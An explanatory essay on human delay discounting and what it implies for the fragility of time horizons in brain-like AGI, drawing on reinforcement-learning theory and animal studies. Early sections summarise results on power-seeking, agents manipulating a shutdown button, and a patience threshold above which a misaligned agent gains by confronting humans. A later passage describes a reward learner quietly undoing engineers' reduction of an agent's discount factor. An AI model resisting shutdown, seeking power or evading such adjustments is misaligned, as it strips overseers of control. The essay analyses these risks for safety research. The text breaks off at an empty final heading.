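# Whether human variation in patience implies fragile or robust time horizons in brain-like AGI

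## Patience, discount rates and brain-like AGI

Delay discounting is the tendency of people and animals to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Patience is the willingness to give up a smaller, sooner reward for a larger, later one, so patient people discount slowly. People vary widely in how fast they discount, and genes, age, drugs and illness all affect the rate.

These differences bear on how robust time horizons would be in brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work a human can and that learns and decides roughly as a brain does. Its concern for the future might depend on a single sensitive parameter, so that a small error could make a short-sighted system far-sighted, or the reverse. Or patience in brains might come from several mechanisms that can partly substitute for one another, such as planning, habits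 and learned norms, in which case a small change to any one of them would have little effect.

### Why an AI's patience matters

A system that cares about next year can use savings, allies and spare computers because these investments have time to pay off, while one that cares only about the next few minutes has little use for them. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces that tendency to preferences about the state of the world in the future, above all weeks, months or more away.

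Several formal results tie the worry to patience, but only partly. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay, so an agent with γ closer to 1 is more patient. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews theorems by Turner and colleagues about a simple agent that can enter a room with many onward options, enter a room with fewer, or shut down. For most ways of assigning rewards, the room with more options is the most likely to be the best choice and shutdown the least likely, at any γ. High patience matters for a further conjecture by Turner and colleagues, that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1.

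Patience also affects how much an agent will sacrifice to avoid being shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves theorems about agents with a shutdown button and finds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a sharp threshold for the discount factor γ in a simple model of a misaligned agent, which gains by confronting humans above the threshold but not below it. If real systems have a similar threshold, it would be risky for an agent near it to have a time horizon that changes abruptly when someone adjusts a setting, because the adjustment could push the agent past the threshold.

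Patience makes a system give weight to distant payoffs, whatever they are, but it isn't enough to make the system dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that some of these can conflict with self-preservation. Survival can therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set. This seems right, so the case for worrying about a far-sighted system also needs premises about the system's goals.

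### How researchers measure patience

Researchers usually measure patience by offering people money. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, asked 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls to choose repeatedly between an immediate reward of $11 to $80 and a reward of $25 to $85 delayed by one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving their choice from one randomly selected trial. The 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire comes from this work. Many later studies use imaginary money instead. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* cites earlier research in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates, so this difference probably matters less than it sounds.

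To turn choices into a number, researchers fit a curve. Yeh, Tegge and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, give the standard one, which the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the delayed reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth now, and k is the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. With k = 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 100), or $50 today. The half-value delay, at which a reward has lost half its value, is 1/k, or 100 days in this case.

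Each item on the questionnaire has a k at which the two options would be worth the same. For the choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, setting 54 = 55 / (1 + 117k) gives k ≈ 0.00016, so only someone with a lower k should wait for the extra dollar. At the other extreme, $31 today against $85 in 7 days gives k ≈ 0.25, so anyone who takes the $31 is discounting very fast. The 27 items cover nine levels of k, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each. The conversions below follow from Mazur's formula.

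| k per day | Half-value delay | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | about 17 years | $98 |
| 0.0004 | about 7 years | $96 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 years | $91 |
| 0.0025 | 13 months | $80 |
| 0.006 | 5.5 months | $63 |
| 0.016 | 2 months | $38 |
| 0.041 | 24 days | $20 |
| 0.1 | 10 days | $9 |
| 0.25 | 4 days | $4 |

Most people take the immediate money when waiting pays little and wait when it pays a lot. The scorer finds where a person switches and estimates k as a value between the levels on either side of the switch. If someone's answers don't switch cleanly, the scorer picks the k that agrees with the most answers.

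The scale spans a factor of about 1,600 from bottom to top, but its patient end should be interpreted with care. The longest delay on the questionnaire is 186 days, so the 17-year figure comes from extending the curve far past the data. The questionnaire also can't distinguish a person whose k is 0.25 from one whose k is 2, because both take the immediate money every time.

A slower method adjusts each offer to the child's previous answer instead of using a fixed list of items. *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* (Sloan, Sanches and colleagues, 2023) analysed a task in which children chose between an immediate sum and $100 after one of seven delays, from six hours to five years. The immediate sum was lowered after a child took it and raised after the child chose to wait. Six such choices at each delay estimate the immediate sum that the child values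 as much as the delayed $100, and the seven estimates together give a discounting curve. The drawback is that the answers are noisy. Of 11,065 children with complete data, only 39% met the usual standard for orderliness (roughly, that value should fall as delay grows).

Researchers usually measure differences in k between people on a logarithmic scale, because a few very impatient people stretch the raw distribution. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), for example, took logarithms of k for all 134,935 people in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*. On this scale, a difference of one standard deviation multiplies k by a fixed factor, which was about ten for the orderly responders among the children that Sloan and colleagues studied. The factor was about eight in *Learning From Loss After Risk*, which used choices between small hypothetical sums and found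 a median k of roughly 0.005 per day. The median half-value delay was therefore about six months, compared with about four years for a person one standard deviation more patient and about 25 days for a person one standard deviation less patient. Some of this spread must be measurement error, but it's hard to believe that most of it is.

The number k summarises a person's choices rather than measuring a setting in the brain. It can vary with the size of the reward even within one sitting. *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the scoring guide for the software package beezdiscounting, includes a sample respondent whose estimated k is about six times higher for medium rewards than for large ones. Someone who needs cash this week also has a good reason to take it now, however much they care about next year, and Sloan and colleagues note that discounting of money is associated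 with financial need.

### Discount factors and temporal-difference learning

AI researchers mostly use a different curve, exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, a reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times its full value. The agent's time horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences still affect its choices, is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

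Many such agents learn by temporal-difference learning, that is, by comparing successive predictions of reward. Having moved from one situation to the next, the agent computes an error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

where r is the reward it has just received and V is its current estimate of the future reward from each situation. It then shifts V(current) a little in the direction of the error. Imagine a tone, then a pause, then a moment that delivers a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9. After enough repetitions the agent values the last moment at 10, the pause at 9 and the tone at 8.1. Value spreads backwards from the reward, shrinking by a tenth at each step, and γ decides how far back it gets before there is too little left to matter.

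Mazur's hyperbolic curve flattens more at long delays than an exponential curve does. With k = 0.01, $100 loses $50 of its value over the first 100 days of delay and only about $17 over the next 100. If an exponential curve also halves the value in the first 100 days, the loss over the next 100 is $25. Madden, Bickel and Jacobs (1999) compared the two curves in *Discounting of delayed rewards in opioid-dependent outpatients* and found that the hyperbolic curve fitted choices better.

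No single γ reproduces a given k at every delay. Someone with k = 0.01 prefers $60 today to $100 in 100 days, because the delayed $100 is worth $50 to them now. If both options are pushed back by 100 days, the $60 is worth $30 and the $100 about $33, so the same person prefers to wait. An agent that discounts exponentially with a fixed γ never reverses its preference merely because time passes. Anyone inferring an AI's γ from human data therefore has to specify which delays they mean.

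### Brain-like AGI and its two subsystems

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AGI whose algorithms for learning and thinking resemble those of the human brain. No such system exists. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes the brain as running a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented and that plans using a learned model of the world. Byrnes distinguishes large language models from this on the grounds that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation.

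Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Byrnes holds that it learns from scratch, meaning that it starts life producing useless output and becomes competent through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It supplies the drives and rewards that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and these signals train the Learning Subsystem. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, calls this picture a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature. But it is contested, and Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

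A programmer building a brain-like AGI would write its reward function and choose its parameters. These are quantities, such as the discount factor γ, that govern how the system works but that it doesn't itself learn. The brain's nearest equivalents to these parameters include the strength of neuromodulators, chemicals like dopamine and serotonin that change how many circuits work at once. The system would learn its plans, habits and norms, and any of them might make it act more or less patiently than its parameters alone would suggest.

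### Fragile and robust horizons

A time horizon is fragile if it changes several-fold when one parameter moves within its ordinary range, and robust if it changes little. The ordinary range is the range found among healthy people for a brain, and the range of values a competent engineer might reasonably pick for an AI. If moving a parameter from the low end of that range to the high end lengthens a system's horizon from one month to a year, the horizon is fragile. If the same move lengthens it from ten months to twelve, the horizon is robust, perhaps because of buffering, where one mechanism compensates for or dilutes a change in another. Many systems would fall in between.

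Whether a robust time horizon is safer than a fragile one depends on what the designers are trying to do. If the horizon is fragile, a mistake in one setting could produce a much more far-sighted system than anyone had tested, but engineers could also reliably shorten the horizon by turning that setting down. If the horizon is robust, neither a mistake nor a deliberate change to the setting would have much effect.

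Variation in patience among people is an obvious source of evidence, but it's easy to infer too much from it. The definitions of fragile and robust concern how strongly a person's patience responds to a single parameter. This is different from how much people differ from one another, and from how much one person's patience changes over the years.

In *Learning From Loss After Risk*, one standard deviation corresponds to a roughly eightfold difference in k. This variation could come from a single parameter to which patience is extremely sensitive, or from a hundred independent influences of equal size. In the second case, a one-standard-deviation change in any one influence would multiply k by only about 1.23, which would shorten the median half-value delay from about 190 days to about 155. Patience would be fragile in the first case and robust in the second, even though the distribution of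 k could be identical in both.

If people all had much the same patience, that would not show that time horizons in brain-like AGI are robust either. Biology might simply hold a very sensitive parameter steady, and an engineer who set that parameter by hand would not have the same protection.

Changes in one person's patience over time are ambiguous in the same way. If someone's discount rate k barely changes in ten years, their time horizon may be robust, or it may be fragile but depend on a key parameter that happened not to change. If someone becomes far more patient between 15 and 30, the cause may be a shift in one neuromodulator, or a combination of learning to plan, finding a steady income and maturing in many other ways.

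To tell whether time horizons are fragile or robust, researchers need to change one parameter, hold everything else fixed and measure how much patience changes. They can't do this cleanly in humans because, for example, a drug that acts on dopamine reaches many circuits at once. In a simulated learning agent, they can do it by editing one number.

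## Theory and simulated agents

Raising an agent's discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases γ by less than 1% but lengthens the agent's time horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. Whether this shows that the horizon is fragile depends on how one measures the change in γ and on whether the longer horizon changes the agent's behavior, which it doesn't always do.

### How sensitive the horizon is to γ

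The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so for very small changes, the percentage change in the horizon is about γ/(1 − γ) times the percentage change in γ. This multiplier is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. For larger changes, an increase in γ changes the horizon more than an equal cut does. Starting from γ = 0.99, a 1% cut shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 50, and a 1% increase lengthens it to 10,000.

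One can also write discounting as a rate, −ln γ, which is about 0.01 per step when γ = 0.99. The horizon is roughly 1 divided by this rate, so the sensitivity is about −1. If the rate rises by 10%, the horizon falls from 100 steps to 91. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ, which behaves in much the same way. The human discount rate k does too, since doubling it halves the half-value delay.

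The move from 0.99 to 0.999 is large when measured as a rate, which falls tenfold. The right measure depends on which quantity the mechanism physically sets, because errors and adjustments affect that quantity. Suppose a brain circuit multiplies its prediction of future reward by a gain of 0.99. Errors of 1% in the gain would put the horizon anywhere from 50 to 10,000 steps, and a 2% error could push γ above 1, where predicted values can grow without limit. If the circuit instead sets how quickly a signal fades, a 1% error changes the horizon by about 1%. Biological parts are rarely accurate to within 1%, so a brain with a long horizon probably doesn't depend on an uncorrected gain so close to 1.

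The same ambiguity affects the human data. One standard deviation in human patience is roughly an eightfold difference. Lengthening an agent's 100-step horizon by that much requires either raising γ by 0.9%, from 0.99 to 0.99875, or cutting the discount rate eightfold. The spread among people could therefore reflect tiny differences in a quantity like γ or very large differences in one like the discount rate.

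Programmers usually set γ itself, but they might not in a brain-like AGI. If such a system took ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 would give it a horizon of ten seconds, and a horizon of one year would need γ ≈ 0.999999997. It's hard to imagine an engineer tuning that number by hand. They would more likely set a rate or give the system another way to deal with the distant future, such as planning in large chunks.

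A change in γ also affects how much value an agent assigns to each situation. *AdaGamma* (2026) proves a limit on this effect for an agent whose behaviour stays fixed. Its values can change by at most

C |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where C depends mainly on the largest possible reward. With C = 1, moving from 0.99 to 0.999 can change a value by up to 900. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step reaches this limit, because its value rises from 100 to 1,000. An equal increase of 0.009 starting from γ = 0.5 can change a value by only 0.04. But an agent's choices depend on which option has the highest value, and the ranking can stay the same even if every value grows tenfold.

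### Thresholds

An agent that always takes the most valuable option changes its choice only when a different option becomes the most valuable. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a simple example. An agent can go left and collect 0.5 on each of two steps, or go right and collect nothing on the first step and 2 on the second. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and going right is worth 2γ, so the two are equal at γ = 1/3. Raising γ from 0.33 to 0.34 therefore reverses the agent's choice, but raising it from 0.34 to 0.99 leaves the choice unchanged, even though the horizon grows from 1.5 steps to 100.

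An agent choosing between a reward S now and a larger reward L after n steps will wait if its discount factor γ is above the threshold (S/L)^(1/n). If S is 60 and L is 100, the threshold is 0.6 for a delay of one step, 0.95 for ten steps and 0.995 for a hundred. Decisions about the distant future therefore have thresholds close to 1, where small changes in γ move the horizon most.

More patience doesn't always push a choice in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes two forks where an agent must go left or right. At the "trap-jackpot" fork, going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, and going right leads to a delayed reward worth 200γ⁴, where γ is the discount factor. The agent switches from left to right when γ rises above about 0.47 (rounded to 0.5 in the paper).

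At the "hazard" fork, going left again pays 10, but going right pays nothing, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². When γ = 0.1, the right branch is worth 4.5, because the 50 is too far away to count for much. When γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.5, because the agent gives some weight to the 50 and half as much to the loss that follows. When γ = 0.9, the loss counts for almost as much as the gain, and the right branch is worth 4.5 again. The agent goes right when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and left when it is lower or higher.

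Someone who tested this agent only at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 would see the same behaviour and might conclude that γ doesn't matter. A tester has to try values in between to find a reversal like this.

A system that faces many choices with different thresholds will seem to change gradually. In the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, for example, each level of k is about 2.5 times the one before, so a person whose k rises 2.5-fold should change only about three answers out of 27. A single high-stakes decision, such as whether to confront humans, has only one threshold, so it would switch all at once.

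### The Blackwell discount factor

Above a value of γ called the Blackwell discount factor, more patience makes no difference to what an agent should do. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and any policy that is best at a γ above the Blackwell factor remains best as γ rises toward 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every decision problem with finitely many situations and actions has such a factor.

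Allamigeon and colleagues explain this by noting that the value of a fixed policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Unless two policies always have equal values, their values can therefore be equal at only finitely many points, so there must be a last crossing before γ reaches 1. The last crossing is at γ = 0.47 for the trap-jackpot fork and γ = 0.72 for the hazard fork.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, estimated a Blackwell factor of about 0.83, a horizon of only six steps, for a small task in which an agent navigates a grid. In another grid, Tessler and Mannor made the agent lose 1 point per step until it reached the goal, but only 0.5 per step while it stood in a puddle on the way. Below a critical γ of about 0.7, the agent stayed in the puddle and scored −11 points when it could have scored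 −6.5.

Behaviour is perfectly robust to changes in γ that stay above the Blackwell factor. The best route across the grid in Dewanto and Gallagher's task is the same whether the horizon is 10 steps or 10,000. But this robustness comes from the grid, which gives a more patient agent nothing extra to exploit. Allamigeon and colleagues review much harder problems, in which the horizon needed to reach the Blackwell factor grows roughly as 2^(n/3) for n situations. With 60 situations, the required horizon could be about a million steps.

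Mathematicians designed those problems to be as bad as possible, and most real tasks are surely easier. But there are always investments with longer delays, such as training a successor or founding an institution, so an AGI might never become so patient that more patience made no difference to it. Engineers also could not easily calculate that threshold beforehand. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it is hard to find even when one knows all the rules of the environment, and that it differs between versions of the same environment.

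Language models have thresholds of this kind too. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of tokens (small chunks of text) spent on reasoning. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one that gives the shortest correct answers among the most accurate policies. If γ is too low, the best policy may give quick answers that are more often wrong. With γ above the threshold, their models gave much shorter answers and were as accurate as models trained without discounting. Each problem has its own threshold, so γ must exceed the highest of them to be safe for a whole set of problems.

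### What happens when researchers change γ

These theorems describe the best possible policy, which a real agent may not find, so Samiei and colleagues also trained simple learning agents with horizons from 2 to 512 steps, and with no discounting. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best when the agents had to collect scattered rewards. When they had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, the best horizons ran from 32 to 512 steps. The range of horizons that worked best was therefore much wider in the second task, where a 16-fold change could make little difference to performance.

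Performance can also change abruptly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studied agents that give up some reward to run noisy tests before committing to an answer. It compared planners that value only reward with agents that minimise "expected free energy", which value information for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. In the Bandit task, an agent looks for the best of four options. It loses 0.5 in reward for each inspection and gains 10 for a right choice or 1 for a wrong one. In the Diagnosis task, it must identify one of four conditions, and it loses 1 for each test and 50 for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of 500 attempts that ended in the right answer.

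| γ | Horizon in steps | Bandit: information-seeking | Bandit: reward-only | Diagnosis: information-seeking | Diagnosis: reward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 97.2 | 90.2 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 86.2 | 70.0 | 97.4 | 89.6 |

When γ rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the information-seeking agents in the Bandit task went from about two inspections to about five, and their success rate rose by 25 percentage points. The reward-only planners hardly changed over the same range. In a third task, Tiger, both kinds of agent succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. The paper's main text describes performance as robust to γ, which is true of Tiger but not of the information-seeking agents in the other two tasks.

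Cooper and Velasquez attribute the jump to horizons too short for the number of tests needed. This can't be the whole explanation, because γ = 0.95 already gives a horizon of 20 steps and the successful agents needed only about five inspections in the Bandit task. It seems more likely that the jump reflects a threshold above which another inspection becomes worthwhile. At γ = 0.95, waiting one more step reduces a reward of up to 10 by 5%, or at most 0.5, which is as much as the inspection itself subtracts. At γ = 0.99, waiting subtracts at most 0.1, so a third inspection was probably worthwhile only at this higher value.

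The effect of γ also depends on the learning algorithm and the rewards. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust the settings of an optimisation program while it ran, and varied γ from 0.9 to 1. They scored agents by the program's running time relative to the size of the problem, so lower scores are better. On the largest problem, agents using deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, improved from 8.2 at γ = 0.9 to 6.0 at γ = 1. When Nguyen and colleagues shifted all the rewards by an amount calculated from typical rewards, the best score was again 6.0, but at γ = 0.99, and agents did slightly worse at γ = 1. Agents using a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), scored between 8.4 and 8.5 whatever γ was.

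PPO got stuck on poor policies for reasons other than its horizon, so a longer horizon had little chance to improve its scores. This makes the flat scores a less reassuring kind of robustness. Similarly, if a change to a brain or an AI doesn't affect its patience, the cause may be a bottleneck elsewhere, and removing it could make the system sensitive to that change.

### Parameters that act through learning

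Some parameters that resemble neuromodulators do not change γ. In *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan built an agent for a Pac-Man-like maze and gave it three global settings. A dopamine-like gain multiplies the temporal-difference error. One serotonin-like setting encourages varied actions, and another subtracts reward when the agent is near a ghost. According to the project's web page, *Mood Swings* (2025), the agent's collision rate was 2.1% at baseline, 4.2% with a high dopamine-like gain and 0.7% with high serotonin-like settings.

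Fumarola and Ruan present this as a way to change behaviour while the network's weights (the numbers it has learned) stay fixed. But in their main experiments, they trained the agent from scratch at each of 36 settings. The settings affect only how the agent learns, so changing them after learning has stopped should not affect its actions. An appendix shows an agent becoming more cautious within tens of steps of a switch in settings, but the traces are described as illustrative. The main experiments are therefore evidence that global settings during training can shift caution gradually. They don't test patience, because γ stayed at 0.99 throughout.

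How quickly a change in γ takes effect also depends on whether the agent uses γ when learning or when acting. In the earlier example, an agent learned with γ = 0.9 to value a tone at 8.1. If a programmer then changes γ to 0.99, the stored value stays at 8.1 until the agent hears the tone and collects the reward again, and it climbs to 9.8 only with repetition. An agent that works out consequences at the moment of choice, and discounts them with the current γ, would change immediately.

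A brain-like AGI might respond weakly to a new discount factor (γ) in the first hour and strongly after a month of further learning. A short test would then make its time horizon look more robust than it is.

### A model of buffering

So far a single number has set each agent's patience. Suppose instead that patience is the average of n mechanisms, each of which varies equally between individuals, and that every pair of mechanisms has correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, and each covariance here is r times the variance of one mechanism. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which is

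(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

times that of a single mechanism. For four unrelated mechanisms this is 0.25, and for four with a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.625. Adding more mechanisms helps less than one might hope, because with r = 0.5 the figure never falls below 0.5.

Averaging also reduces the effect of deliberately changing one mechanism. Suppose a change would lengthen the horizon eightfold if that mechanism alone set it. If the horizon instead depends on four mechanisms, with the logarithms of their horizons averaged equally, the same change lengthens it by a factor of 8^(1/4), or about 1.7. If the changed mechanism carries 70% of the weight, the factor is 8^0.7, or about 4.3, and the horizon is fragile again. Mixing several discount rates in a brain would reduce the effect of changing any one of them in the same way.

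This protection works only against changes to one component. A global change that shifts all four mechanisms by a factor of eight lengthens the overall horizon by the same factor. Neuromodulators could well produce global changes, and so could a γ that every part of an AI shares.

Mechanisms needn't combine by averaging. Suppose that each of four mechanisms has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough for patient behaviour, patience fails only when all four do, which happens 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. If all four are necessary, patience fails 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. But if a common cause, such as exhaustion, also disables all four mechanisms 5% of the time, even a person who needs only one of them will fail slightly more than 5% of the time.

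Human patience probably involves both arrangements. A careful plan, an automatic payment or a family habit of thrift could each be enough to make someone save for retirement. But choosing $100 next month over $60 today seems to require several things together, including understanding the offer, believing the money will come and resisting the $60.

Backup mechanisms that make patience robust also make short-sightedness fragile. For example, designers might want an AI to ignore the distant future when any one of four mechanisms could make it far-sighted. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the AI has a 59% chance of becoming far-sighted, and every additional mechanism raises that risk.

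### Dilution and active compensation

In the models above, when one mechanism changes, the others stay the same and only dilute its effect. In active compensation, the others adjust to push the system back towards its earlier state, which can reduce the effect much more. A regulator that cancelled 90% of a change, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce an eightfold lengthening of the horizon to a factor of 8^0.1, or about 1.2.

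Much of the evidence on compensation in neural circuits comes from crabs. A small group of neurons in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion produces a regular pattern of activity, the pyloric rhythm. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the parameters important to such circuits vary two- to sixfold and argues that each animal has found its own way to produce a good enough rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks from Marder's work that have the same firing pattern despite completely different ion channels and synapses.

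Biologists call cases like this "degeneracy", in which structurally different parts produce the same result. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* distinguishes it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. Degeneracy should be common. As *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains, a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so many combinations of parameters must produce the same output.

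This doesn't imply that one could change any of these parameters without much effect. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of two parameters, which are 1 and 6 in one animal, 2 and 3 in another, and 6 and 1 in a third. The first parameter varies sixfold between the animals and all three have an output of 6, yet doubling that parameter in any of them doubles the output. The variation between these animals shows that their parameters are coordinated.

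Perturbing neural circuits, or models of them, gives mixed results. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* examines a 31-parameter model of the crab circuit to find which parameters can compensate for one another. It notes that neural systems can be robust to some parameter changes and highly sensitive to others. Marder found that crabs cope well with large disturbances, including changes in temperature and acidity.

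Circuits with nearly identical rhythms can still respond differently to extreme disturbances. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how they "crash" in different ways under extreme temperature, a global change that affects every part of the circuit. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes something similar in model neurons, which can behave alike in one environment and differently in another because their internal parameters differ. By analogy, two AIs might be equally patient in every test and still diverge in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

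Active compensation requires detecting that something has gone wrong. Nerve cells can do this for their own activity. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* describes how a neuron whose firing rate has shifted could restore it through any of several sets of changes. It is less clear what would detect a problem with patience. A person who runs out of money every month may learn to budget, but that takes months and depends on noticing the problem.

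Timing can distinguish the two kinds of buffering. With dilution, the effect of changing one mechanism is small from the start and stays small. With active compensation, the effect may be large at first and then shrink as the rest of the system adjusts. A study that tests people a few hours after a single dose of a drug could therefore miss slow compensation.

Artificial agents can compensate for a short horizon too. Tessler and Mannor trained an agent that discounted future rewards, while a separate learner adjusted its rewards so that it would do well on the undiscounted total. They proved that suitable rewards exist for any discount factor γ above zero in tasks of fixed length, although the rewards may have to change over time. A short-sighted agent can behave like a far-sighted one because it receives some reward immediately for actions whose benefits come much later, much as a person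 might enjoy watching their savings grow.

The same arrangement could defeat an attempt to make a system safer. If engineers lowered γ in an agent like this one but left the reward learner running, the learner would gradually find new rewards to suit the lower γ. The agent's behaviour would drift back towards the long term even though γ stayed low.

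## Animal recordings and stimulation

A programmer chooses γ for a simulated agent, but whether a brain contains anything like γ is an empirical question. Neuroscientists have mostly investigated it by studying two neuromodulators, serotonin and dopamine.

### Serotonin and waiting

In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that serotonin sets γ, so that more serotonin would mean a longer time horizon. Much of the forebrain's serotonin comes from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. If Doya was right, a change in that cluster could alter the horizons of many circuits at once.

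Some early recordings fitted the proposal. *Activation of the central serotonergic system in response to delayed but not omitted rewards* (2011) reports that serotonin neurons became more active while rats waited for food or water. But this activity may not have caused the rats to wait.

In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) used mice whose serotonin neurons respond to blue light, so they could switch the neurons on directly. Each mouse had to keep its nose in a food port until a pellet arrived. In some trials no pellet came, and the mouse eventually gave up. The table shows how long the mice waited in those trials, with and without a short pulse of blue light at the start.

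| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay before food | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s | +14% |
| 75% | 2 | 3 s | 7.84 s | 8.89 s | +13% |
| 50% | 1 | 3 s | 6.04 s | 6.19 s | not significant |
| 50% | 3 | 3 s | 6.60 s | 6.85 s | not significant |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s | not significant |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s | not significant |
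| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s | +11% |
| 75% | 1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 12.26 s | 14.48 s | +18% |
| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s | +34% |
| 75% | 1 | 10 s | 17.55 s | 19.40 s | +11% |

A higher γ can't easily explain this pattern. A 75% chance of one pellet and a 25% chance of three have the same expected reward, 0.75 pellets, and the delay was three seconds in both cases. Raising γ should therefore have made waiting more valuable by the same amount. Yet stimulation lengthened the wait by 14% in the first case and not at all in the second. (The results at 50% are less clear, because only three mice took those tests and they did wait slightly longer with stimulation.)

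Miyazaki and colleagues suggest instead that serotonin makes a mouse more confident that food is coming. The longer the mouse waits without getting a pellet, the more reason it has to think that this is a trial without food. In one of their simulations, stimulation raises the mouse's initial estimate of the chance of food from 0.75 to 0.95. The odds go from 3:1 to 19:1, so the mouse needs about six times as much evidence before it gives up. When food always comes at the same moment, that evidence arrives soon after the moment has passed. When food might come after 2, 6 or 10 seconds, the evidence builds up slowly, so the same boost in confidence makes the mouse wait much longer.

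This explains the effect of uncertain timing rather well, but it explains the effect of probability less well, because Miyazaki and colleagues partly assume that effect. In their model, stimulation raises an estimate of 0.75 to 0.89, but one of 0.25 only to 0.30.

Waiting at a food port also isn't quite patience, since the mouse has no smaller, sooner reward to give up. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) reviews an experiment that did offer one. Activating serotonin neurons made animals choose the larger, later reward more often, and inhibiting the neurons at the moment of decision made the animals more impulsive. So some version of Doya's proposal may still be right.

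But the effect depends on where the serotonin goes. Activating only the serotonin fibres that reach the nucleus accumbens, a reward area in the striatum, promoted choices of the later reward but had no effect on waiting at the port. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting for future rewards* (2020) reports that activating fibres to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had a strong effect on waiting. Activating fibres to the medial prefrontal cortex prolonged waiting only when the timing of food was uncertain. It's hard to see why the effects would differ between these regions if serotonin simply set one γ for the whole brain.

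Doya and colleagues now conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources an animal has available. An animal with plenty of both can learn gradually, explore, plan further ahead and discount less steeply. They acknowledge that many observations don't fit. But if they are right, serotonin would be a reason to worry about robustness, because planning could not offset a change in discounting if the same chemical pushed both in the same direction.

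### Serotonin as a signal of value

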